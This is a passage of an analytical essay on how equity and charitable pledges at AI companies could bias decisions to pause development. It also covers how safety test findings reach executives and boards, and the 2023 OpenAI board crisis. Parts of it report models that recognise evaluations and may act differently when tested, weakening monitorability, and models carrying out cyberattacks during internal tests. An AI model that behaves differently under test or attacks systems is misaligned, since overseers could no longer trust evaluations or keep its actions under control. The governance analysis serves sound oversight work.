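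When people can sell their shares also matters. Before a company is listed, employees can usually sell only when it arranges for investors to buy their shares, and OpenAI's staff were waiting for such a sale when the board removed Altman in November 2023. After a listing, insiders face a lock-up, a period when they may not sell. Fore reports that Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day and another 35 percent after the company announces its 2026 earnings.

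Suppose a pause lowers the company's share price by 20 percent for six months, after which it recovers. An employee who has to sell shares during that period, perhaps to buy a house, gets $800,000 for shares that were worth $1 million before the pause. A colleague with the same shares who can wait loses nothing, so only the first employee has a financial reason to oppose the pause.

### Why options reward risk

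A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price K, called the strike price. If the share price S is above K, the holder can buy at K, sell at S and keep the difference. If S is below K, the holder doesn't use the option. The payoff is S − K or zero, whichever is larger.

An option with a strike price of 50 is worth 30 if the holder exercises it when the share price is 80. Suppose the company could launch a product that is equally likely to send the share price to 0 or to 160. The expected share price would still be 80, so shareholders would gain nothing on average. But the option would pay 110 half the time and nothing otherwise, which raises its expected payoff from 30 to 55.

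An option holder can even profit from a launch that is bad for the company. If the chance of success were 30 percent, the share's expected value would drop from 80 to 48, while the option's expected payoff would rise from 30 to 33. The launch breaks even for shareholders at a 50 percent chance of success, and for option holders at about 27 percent.

This assumes that people care only about the average payoff. An engineer whose savings are all in options may well prefer a guaranteed 30 to an even chance of 110 or nothing, so options can also make people cautious.

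The strike price matters too, and at Anthropic it is mostly very low. Cameron counts about 1.8 billion employee options with an average strike price of $2.91, as well as more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At a share price of $83, exercising an average option gains the holder $80.09. If the share price instead had an equal chance of being $0 or $166, the expected gain would be $81.55, less than 2 percent higher. These options therefore behave almost exactly like shares, giving their holders a reason to dislike both a pause and anything that might ruin the company.

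A new option normally has a strike price close to the current share price. An employee with options at a strike price of $83 would gain nothing by exercising now but could expect $41.50 from the same gamble. So the people whose pay most rewards risk are likely to be recent hires, who rarely decide whether to launch a model.

### Limited liability

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. If a company causes more damage than it is worth, courts can take everything it owns but can't pursue its shareholders for the rest. This gives shareholders something like an option on the whole company, since they keep the gains while the public bears any losses beyond the company's value.

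In the cost–loss rule, limited liability caps the owners' L at the value of their company. Executive A's threshold rose from 2 percent to 20 percent when A counted only the company's losses of 100 instead of the full 1,000, and the owners of a company worth 100 would have the same 20 percent threshold. If the disaster were twice as bad, the public's threshold would halve to 1 percent, but the owners' would stay at 20. Owners of a company close to bankruptcy have almost no financial reason to avoid a disaster. If the company were worth only 20, their threshold would reach 100 percent.

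Limited liability matters less for a company as valuable as Anthropic. A company worth more than $1 trillion could pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears from AI agents, if a court held it responsible. Proving responsibility may be difficult when several companies' models are running on the same networks. Limited liability is also irrelevant to the risk of human extinction, because the shareholders would die too. An executive might still care more about their own life than about eight billion others, but not because of company law.

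### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders own about 240 million shares each, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). All seven have pledged to give 80 percent of their equity to philanthropic causes.

| Per founder, at $83 a share | Before giving | After giving away 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 240 million | 48 million |
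| Value | $19.9 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Loss if the price falls 10% | $2.0 billion | $0.4 billion |

For a founder who cares only about the money they will keep, the pledge cuts the personal loss from a fall in the share price by four-fifths. Each founder also sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering for roughly $280 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, so no fall in the price would change how they live.

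Anthropic's founders still own nearly all of the shares they have promised to give away. The company's share-offering document describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the timing and recipients as undecided (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A founder who changed their mind would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

A donor may also want the shares to rise for the sake of the causes they support. At $83, each founder's pledge is worth $15.9 billion to charity, and a 10 percent fall would reduce it by $1.6 billion. Let w be how much a founder values a donated dollar compared with a dollar they keep. In billions of dollars, the fall then costs the founder:

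0.4 + 1.6w

If w is 0, the cost is $0.4 billion. If w is 1, it is $2.0 billion, the same as with no pledge. For a sincere philanthropist, w could easily be more than 1, because another dollar does very little for someone who already has $4 billion but might do a lot for someone with malaria. A generous founder can therefore have a stronger motive to protect the share price than a selfish one who has made the same pledge.

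Anthropic's donation matching can give employees an even larger charitable interest in the share price. An employee quoted in the discussion of Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025) says the company matches three shares for every one donated, on up to half of a relatively early employee's equity, and one for one on up to a quarter of a later employee's. If an early employee with $10 million in shares pledges half, the company adds $15 million, so charities are due $20 million and the employee keeps $5 million. A 10 percent fall in the share price would then cost the employee and the charities a total of $2.5 million, compared with $1 million without the pledge.

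*Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) relays a rough TechCrunch estimate that implies about $136 billion for charity at the offer price, from staff pledges, the company's matching shares and shares that Anthropic has set aside in a Public Benefit Fund. The founders' pledges would add $112 billion. If everyone keeps their promises, a 10 percent fall in the share price would cost charities about $25 billion.

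For that reason, a donor could reasonably continue despite a small risk. But anyone who cares enough about strangers to count that $25 billion should also count what strangers would lose in a disaster. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, a pause that lowered its probability by a quarter of a percentage point would prevent $25 billion in expected losses. Executives who put the risk of catastrophe at 10 or 25 percent therefore can't use their donations alone to justify continuing, unless they also think a pause would remove almost none of the risk.

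Charitable shares could also affect the company's critics. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that donors who share a workplace, a social circle and a financial interest in Anthropic will tend to fund similar kinds of AI safety work. The essay concedes that drug company employees donate to groups that criticise their industry, and it presents its claim as a testable prediction. If the prediction is right, some of the organisations best placed to call for a pause will depend on money that a pause would reduce.

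### What Altman, safety staff and directors own

In an interview recorded in September 2026, Altman confirmed that he has no direct equity in OpenAI, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment made via the start-up programme Y Combinator (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). His salary was $76,001 a year (Burleigh, 2025, *OpenAI may soon be the most valuable private company*). OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received stock worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), so a fall in the company's value would probably cost an ordinary engineer more than the chief executive.

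Sam Altman has large investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. Rajan (2026), in *Sam Altman has $2 billion stake in OpenAI-linked firms*, summarises a Reuters report on court documents that list $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. These figures are the size of his holdings, not the amount he would lose in a pause. Stripe has many other customers, and Helion's value depends first on whether fusion works. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected OpenAI's confidential application for a stock market listing to bring closer scrutiny of these interests, but Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026.

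There are no separate figures for safety staff. Scholl (2024) wrote in *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* that nearly all employees of AI companies receive much of their pay in equity, including the people who judge whether new models are safe. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, considered refusing equity but decided to accept it. He wanted to be able to donate, and also mentioned his family, security and freedom to change careers. He called the conflict of interest real and said it was greatest for leaders, who have the most equity and influence.

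Directors' financial interests vary more than any other group's. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees who elect most of its board as "financially disinterested". That description doesn't cover the directors, two of whom, Dario and Daniela Amodei, each own shares worth about $20 billion. Altman, who sits on OpenAI's board, owns almost no shares in the company.

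### Whether money explains the disagreement

If money were the main reason why colleagues disagree about pausing, people with large holdings would want to continue and people with small ones would want to stop. A few prominent cases give a mixed picture:

| Person | Financial interest | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | About $19.9 billion in Anthropic | Continues development and calls for shared limits |
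| Jared Kaplan | About $19.9 billion in Anthropic | Signed the employees' petition for tools to slow AI |
| Sam Altman | No direct equity in OpenAI | Continues development, with several short pauses |
| Jacob Coxon | No vested equity in Anthropic, some in OpenAI | Resigned and criticised both companies |

Altman is the clearest counterexample, since he leads one of the fastest-moving companies without being paid in its shares. He told an interviewer that OpenAI's mission will come first once the company is listed, and that if the share price drops as a result, "then it falls". Asked whether he was doing the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true" than money. He described the job as the most interesting and most impactful in the world. A long pause would take some of that away, so even an executive without shares can have a high personal C.

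Kaplan's signature on the petition is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that financial interests shape views on a pause. The petition asked for help in slowing the whole industry, which might leave Anthropic's lead and much of its value intact. Amodei's proposals for limits among democracies might do the same. A founder who supported a long pause by Anthropic alone would give up much more.

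Samuel Marks has said that more senior Anthropic employees are more concerned about the risks. Senior employees have often been there longer and hold more shares, so if he is right, large holdings haven't stopped people from believing in the danger. They might instead affect how useful people think a pause would be. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, has said that if he ran an AI company and couldn't tell whether its model was dangerous, his decision would depend on what a pause could accomplish, which he called "an inherently difficult political judgement". He was speaking only for himself, and his answer is sensible. But when a judgement rests on so little evidence, a financial interest could bias it without anybody noticing.

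An Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith doubts that equity influences decisions much. The employee says they hardly think about the value of their equity when arguing inside the company for something that would lose it business. They consider friends, colleagues and the wish to keep a good job to be much stronger sources of bias. Another participant answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Both may be right. If social pressure is the stronger influence, taking away everyone's shares would change fewer decisions than critics hope.

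How much an owner would lose from a pause also depends on the share of the company they hold. Amodei owned only about 2 percent of Anthropic before the listing, according to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026), so he would bear about $2 of every $100 that a pause cost its shareholders. Amazon and Google own far more, with shares worth about $316 billion between them. A 10 percent fall in the value of those shares would cost them over $31 billion, so they have a stronger financial reason than any founder to object to a pause.

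### Evidence from other industries

Outside AI, economists have measured whether stock options make executives take more risk. This is hard to measure because companies may give more options to executives who already face risky opportunities. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, addressed this problem by studying multi-year pay plans. Under some of these plans, the value of a chief executive's new options stays level for a few years, then jumps when the next plan begins. The schedule is set years earlier, so the date of the jump has little to do with the company's current prospects.

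"How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?" (Shue and Townsend, 2017) found that a 10 percent increase in the value of a chief executive's new options raised the volatility of the company's share price by 2.8 to 4.2 percent, largely because the company borrowed more. This is good evidence that options can change what executives do. However, the options in the study had strike prices equal to the share price when the company granted them, unlike most of Anthropic's, and a more volatile share price is very different from a catastrophe. The result applies best to an executive with a large new grant of options. It applies only weakly to founders who own ordinary shares, and not at all to Altman, who has no options.

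Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, compared the pay and shareholdings of almost a hundred bank chief executives before the 2008 crisis with their banks' performance during it. Banks whose chief executives had more option pay did no worse than others, and there was some evidence that banks did worse when the chief executive's interests were more closely aligned with those of shareholders. The chief executives had not sold their shares ahead of the crisis, and many lost enormous sums. Their large shareholdings didn't make them careful, but they seem to have believed the risks were worth taking, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they knowingly gambled with other people's money.

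The standing of risk staff may matter as much as the chief executive's pay. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored more than seventy large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score included whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses and better stock returns during it. Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers, so the officers may explain only part of the difference. Bank risk officers also had decades of loan losses to learn from, and no comparable record exists for people testing a new AI model.

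### Paying safety staff in cash

Scholl proposes paying risk evaluators in cash, so that they lose nothing by raising an alarm. In the discussion of his essay, one participant said a mid-level researcher in 2024 earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At that rate, replacing equity with cash for fifty evaluators would cost about $30 million a year. That is small compared with Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Sataua.

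The main objection to paying evaluators in cash is that a warning is more persuasive when the person giving it stands to lose money. An evaluator with shares can tell colleagues that a pause will hurt them all equally, while one paid in cash may look like an outsider with nothing to lose. One reply is that a company should act on the estimated risk, and that its process is broken if the evaluator's sacrifice affects the response. Companies should work that way, but the objection is about how they work now. Outside the company, a warning from an evaluator paid in cash is probably more persuasive, because many people already suspect AI researchers of exaggerating the danger to promote their products.

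Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would leave other pressures in place. Carlsmith points out that an employee may also keep quiet to protect a salary. If the company paid its evaluators less overall than its other researchers, it would lose some of the people it most needs. If it paid only its evaluators in cash, executives who still held shares would decide whether to pause.

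## How safety findings reach the people who decide

Even an evaluator with no money at stake can fail to influence a decision, because the people who decide whether to pause usually see only a report on the tests, or a summary of that report.

Part of the route is public because frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards and who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the routes that applied in 2025. At OpenAI, staff put their test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders who recommend safeguards, though top leadership can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and reverse a decision. At Anthropic, similar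 reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy. These two decided and shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

At each step, somebody can shorten, soften or delay a finding:

| Step | Who can change the message | How |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Managers who set the launch date | Give testers less time |
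| Writing the report | Authors and the colleagues who edit it | Leave out doubts or awkward examples |
| Outside review | The company, through its terms with the reviewer | Limit access, redact evidence or start the review late |
| Executive decision | The chief executive and senior advisers | Judge the risk tolerable and report only that judgement |
| Board oversight | Executives who prepare the board's papers | Send a short summary, or send it after the decision |

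### How long the tests last

OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before it released GPT-4 in 2023 (Schuett, 2023, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*). In July 2024 the Washington Post reported employees' claims that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testers' time from months to days. OpenAI denied cutting corners and said that automation had made its testing more efficient.

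OpenAI has since shown that it will move a launch date, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Under the rules it published that November, a model must pass one review before employees start using it and another before its release. Outsiders have also begun to examine how companies use AI internally. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside their companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported on the assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

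Outside testers can still have little time. METR (2026) had ten business days to run its own tests before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

The value of extra time depends on how hard the danger is to find. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model would cause serious harm, and that testers examining such a model have a 5 percent chance of discovering the problem on each working day. Ten days of testing would reveal it 40 percent of the time, and six months almost always. If the testers find nothing, the remaining probability of harm is:

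p = πm / (πm + 1 − π)

Here π is the probability before testing that the model is dangerous, p is that probability after the model passes, and m is the chance that a dangerous model passes. The formula assumes that safe models always pass. After ten days m is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, so p has fallen only from 10 percent to about 6 percent. After six months, or about 125 working days, p is about 0.02 percent. In both cases the testers would report finding nothing, so an executive who heard only that would not know which of the two risks the company was taking.

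### When a model suspects a test

More time helps less if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines frontier models before their release. AI models are commonly monitored by other models that read their actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model usually considered that it might be in an evaluation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

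A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would in ordinary use, but this is hard to check, so colleagues can also disagree about how much a passed test shows. Suppose two people start with a 10 percent probability of harm, have a threshold of 2 percent, and see the model pass. One thinks that a dangerous model would have had a 10 percent chance of passing. The formula gives this person a remaining risk of 1.1 percent, so they continue. The other thinks that a dangerous model would probably have recognised the test and had a 90 percent chance of passing. Their remaining risk is 9.1 percent, so they want to pause.

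Neither is being careless or dishonest. More tests of the same kind would not settle their disagreement, which is about how much a pass shows. Bad results can be disputed too, since a model might attack a system because it treats the situation as an exercise. So an executive who wants to launch can discount a bad result in good faith, just as a worried researcher can discount a good one. Records of what a model does in ordinary use might persuade both, but the company can collect them only after it starts using the model.

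### What goes into the report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In the February 2026 edition, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, based partly on a survey about how people used the models. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests, so anyone who had relied on the report in February would have been right without having good grounds.

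A report can also omit information without containing an error. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. Anthropic regards a doubling as the point at which AI that improves itself may start to become a problem, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, but the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

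The public wording, "less than two", was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also publicly admitted being less confident about this. But METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A board summary can lose the same kind of detail, and a director who knows that the company is just short of a limit may want to act before the company reaches it.

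Reports can also come after the decisions they describe. The August report revealed that Anthropic employees were already heavily using a model more capable than any the company had released. Anthropic reviews models separately before internal use, so its executives did not have to wait for the report, but outsiders did. The company also raised its rating for one kind of risk, a model tampering with the systems or decisions of an organisation that uses it, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

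Laboratories can guard against softened findings by letting colleagues who didn't write a report criticise it under their own names. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with a review by two other employees, one of them Evan Hubinger, and another by METR. Anthropic's August 2026 report has a section for a review by Claude, although the report assesses Claude models.

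### What METR concluded about Anthropic

In October, METR gave its view of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

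"Low" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a model's limited abilities protect people only until a more capable model arrives. Testers are also finding those limits harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought, partly because of information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

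METR read the internal version of the August report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, but a director who read only the public version would have had a false impression of how strong the monitoring was.

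METR described this review as relatively lightweight. It used only Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or prevent its publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

The terms have since improved. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, but it can redact confidential material. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

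That concern is reasonable, since helping rivals catch up would also make any later pause less effective. But withholding the evidence means readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations. Directors could avoid this problem by asking to see the evidence or questioning METR in private.

Even a well-informed review may come too late to affect the decision it examines. On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models Anthropic had sixteen weeks earlier, on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A review published that late can influence what a company does with its next model, but not the choice it has already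 made about the current one.

### Why directors inherit management's threshold

Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on management for most of their information. Schuett warns that executives may tell directors what they seem to want to hear. In 2023, OpenAI's directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Even when nobody is trying to hide anything, a board can end up with management's risk threshold.

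Suppose testers assess ten launches and put the risk of serious harm at 1 percent for four of them, 3 percent for two, 5 percent for two, 8 percent for one and 12 percent for one. Management has a threshold of 10 percent and tells the board only about launches above it. A director with a threshold of 2 percent would want to stop six launches but hears about only one, so management's threshold applies in practice, whatever the director's is.

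It doesn't help much if the director finds out how management chooses what to report. The nine unreported launches have an average risk of about 3 percent, which is above the director's threshold. With nothing else to go on, the director should stop all nine, including the four that are safe enough. Using Executive A's figures from the earlier example, in which a pause costs 10 and removes half the risk of a loss of 1,000, the expected losses are:

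| Director's choice for the nine launches | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Let all nine go ahead | 280 |
| Stop all nine | 230 |
| Stop only the five with a risk above 2% | 210 |

The last option is the best, but it requires the testers' estimates. Without them, a director has to choose between obstructing everything and trusting management, and most will probably trust management.

A verbal rating can cause the same problem. An executive with a threshold of 10 percent may sincerely describe an 8 percent risk as low, and a director may take "low" to mean less than 1 percent. Anthropic's 2025 policy did better in one respect, because it gave the board the underlying reports as well as the decision. Those reports help only directors who have time to read them closely, and the August 2026 risk report alone was 186 pages long.

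### Internal audit

Many companies in other industries have a team of internal auditors who check whether the company's risk management works. They are employees, but they are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. Schuett argues that frontier developers should have such a team too.

A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far it can trust those figures. In the example of the ten launches, the auditors could tell the director that management was reporting only risks above 10 percent, without having to estimate any of the risks again.

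Schuett proposes that auditors question how staff choose which dangers to test for, and challenge biased interpretations when staff discuss the results. A pause is expensive, so the people involved have a strong reason to conclude that their safeguards are good enough. Auditors would also attend meetings, interview employees and read documents to find out whether the company was following its safety framework.

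Schuett admits that auditors annoy the people they examine and can slow decisions. He thinks they would plausibly have found flaws in OpenAI's risk assessment of GPT-4, which could have delayed its release by further weeks or months. He believes such a delay might have been in OpenAI's own interest, but an executive with rivals close behind might disagree. Senior managers also often find informal ways to influence auditors, which is why Schuett wants outside reviewers as well. The work also depends on the auditors' skills, and few of them understand both auditing and AI.

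Studies of other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud. But financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with settled standards, and there are no equivalent standards for AI risk. If two colleagues disagree about whether a model recognised that it was being tested, an auditor can make sure the board hears both views but probably can't say who is right.

When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit team of this kind, judging by public information. Stelling and colleagues later found partial commitments at a few companies. Microsoft's framework mentioned "independent internal audit", but it was unclear whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only check that staff had followed procedures. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promised internal audits of compliance with its policy. Anthropic referred to internal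 compliance reviews without describing an audit team. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, made no such commitment in their frameworks. Large listed companies usually have internal auditors, but these frameworks gave them no stated role in AI safety.

### How the frameworks score on governance

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25 percent for a partial treatment with few details, 50 percent for a decent one with important gaps, and 75 percent for a detailed one with minor gaps. Firm commitments score higher than statements about what a company "may" do. The overall scores are weighted averages. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked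 the results.

The median score for governance was 20 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's 49 percent.

| Company | Governance overall | Board risk committee | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| G42 | 38% | 10% or less | 25% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |

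These scores measure what companies promised in writing, so a careful company with a vague document would score lower than one that ignored a detailed document. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they had scored. Anthropic received 75 percent for external audit, although under its policy, outside reviewers would check only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures kept anyone safe.

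The low scores do not mean that better governance is impractical, since a company that copied the best provision from each of the others would have scored 75 percent. But all twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The terms METR obtained from Anthropic in October 2026 go further than any of these frameworks did.

A board can have authority without independent information, as OpenAI's case shows. Its safety committee had one of the two highest scores for board oversight because it could demand reports and reverse decisions. But those reports would come from OpenAI's leadership, and the framework gave the directors no auditors of their own to check them.

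## The OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Within five days, nearly all employees had threatened to leave and Altman was back in his job. Most of the people who took part have since said the problem was that the directors no longer believed what Altman told them. Many outsiders had assumed that the directors wanted to slow down and Altman did not.

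Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed against OpenAI and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had broken a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Former directors and executives gave sworn testimony at the trial in spring 2026. Musk lost on 18 May. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The judge agreed and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). The verdict therefore doesn't settle whose account of 2023 is true.

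### The board's legal power

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit company, and the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. Investors had no say in that decision, and even Microsoft, which invested $10 billion that year, had no seat on the board.

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

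David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to its mission because it has no owners. He said they don't manage the organisation, but they choose the chief executive and may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers had paid Schizer at least $300,000 by the time he testified, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), but OpenAI has not disputed that the board had the power to dismiss the chief executive. The law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of OpenAI's next board hired to review the events, also concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion".

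McCauley testified that the structure had made her "cautiously optimistic" when she joined in 2018, because its designers had meant it to withstand pressure from investors. It could work only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed.

### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever's deposition of 1 October 2025, excerpted in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, gives the most detailed account of how the dismissal began. He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but thought it impossible while most directors were friendly with Altman. Several directors then left for various reasons, and those friendly with Altman lost their majority.

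Sutskever discussed his concerns with the three independent directors, and at least one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked for supporting screenshots. Sutskever sent all three a 52-page memo. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", weakening his executives and setting them against each other. When asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination." He sent the memo in an email that would disappear after it was read because he feared leaks. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way" to make the discussions disappear. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

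Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that she had given Altman a list of complaints in September 2022. She had written that constant panic about projects and goals was producing "chaos and churn", and had asked Altman to bring criticism to her directly. At the trial she called her concerns "completely management related". Toner testified that the directors' own concerns had advanced substantially because of what Murati and Sutskever told them.

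Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever admitted that he had checked very little. The memo repeated a claim that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, which he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. He never asked Lightcap about it, nor did he ask Brockman about the claim that the payments company Stripe had fired him. "It didn't occur to me," he said. The memo suggested several people whom the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever did not know whether they had done so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but had not learned any facts that changed his view.

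The directors may have hurried to dismiss Altman because they risked losing Toner's vote. In October 2023 she had published a paper that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported removing her. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports McCauley's testimony that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner to go. Four of the six directors, including Toner, were prepared to dismiss Altman. If she had left first, the majority would have been three of five, and Altman would have kept his job if one of the three had changed their mind. Sutskever himself blamed the haste on the board's inexperience "in board matters".

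### Five days in November

On 16 November Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day in a statement that gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board in a call that he said lasted eight minutes and included no explanation. He resigned soon afterwards and began planning a new company with Altman. In testimony that Lopatto (2026) covered for The Verge, Brockman called the board's actions "wrongly conceived, wrongly executed".

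According to a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, senior executives at one meeting gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said they would all quit otherwise. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled executives telling the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. He recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'".

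That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic. Sutskever testified that they discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it. He was very unhappy with the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more open to it, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner has disputed Sutskever's account, as Mowshowitz notes in his commentary on the deposition, *The Battle of the Board*.

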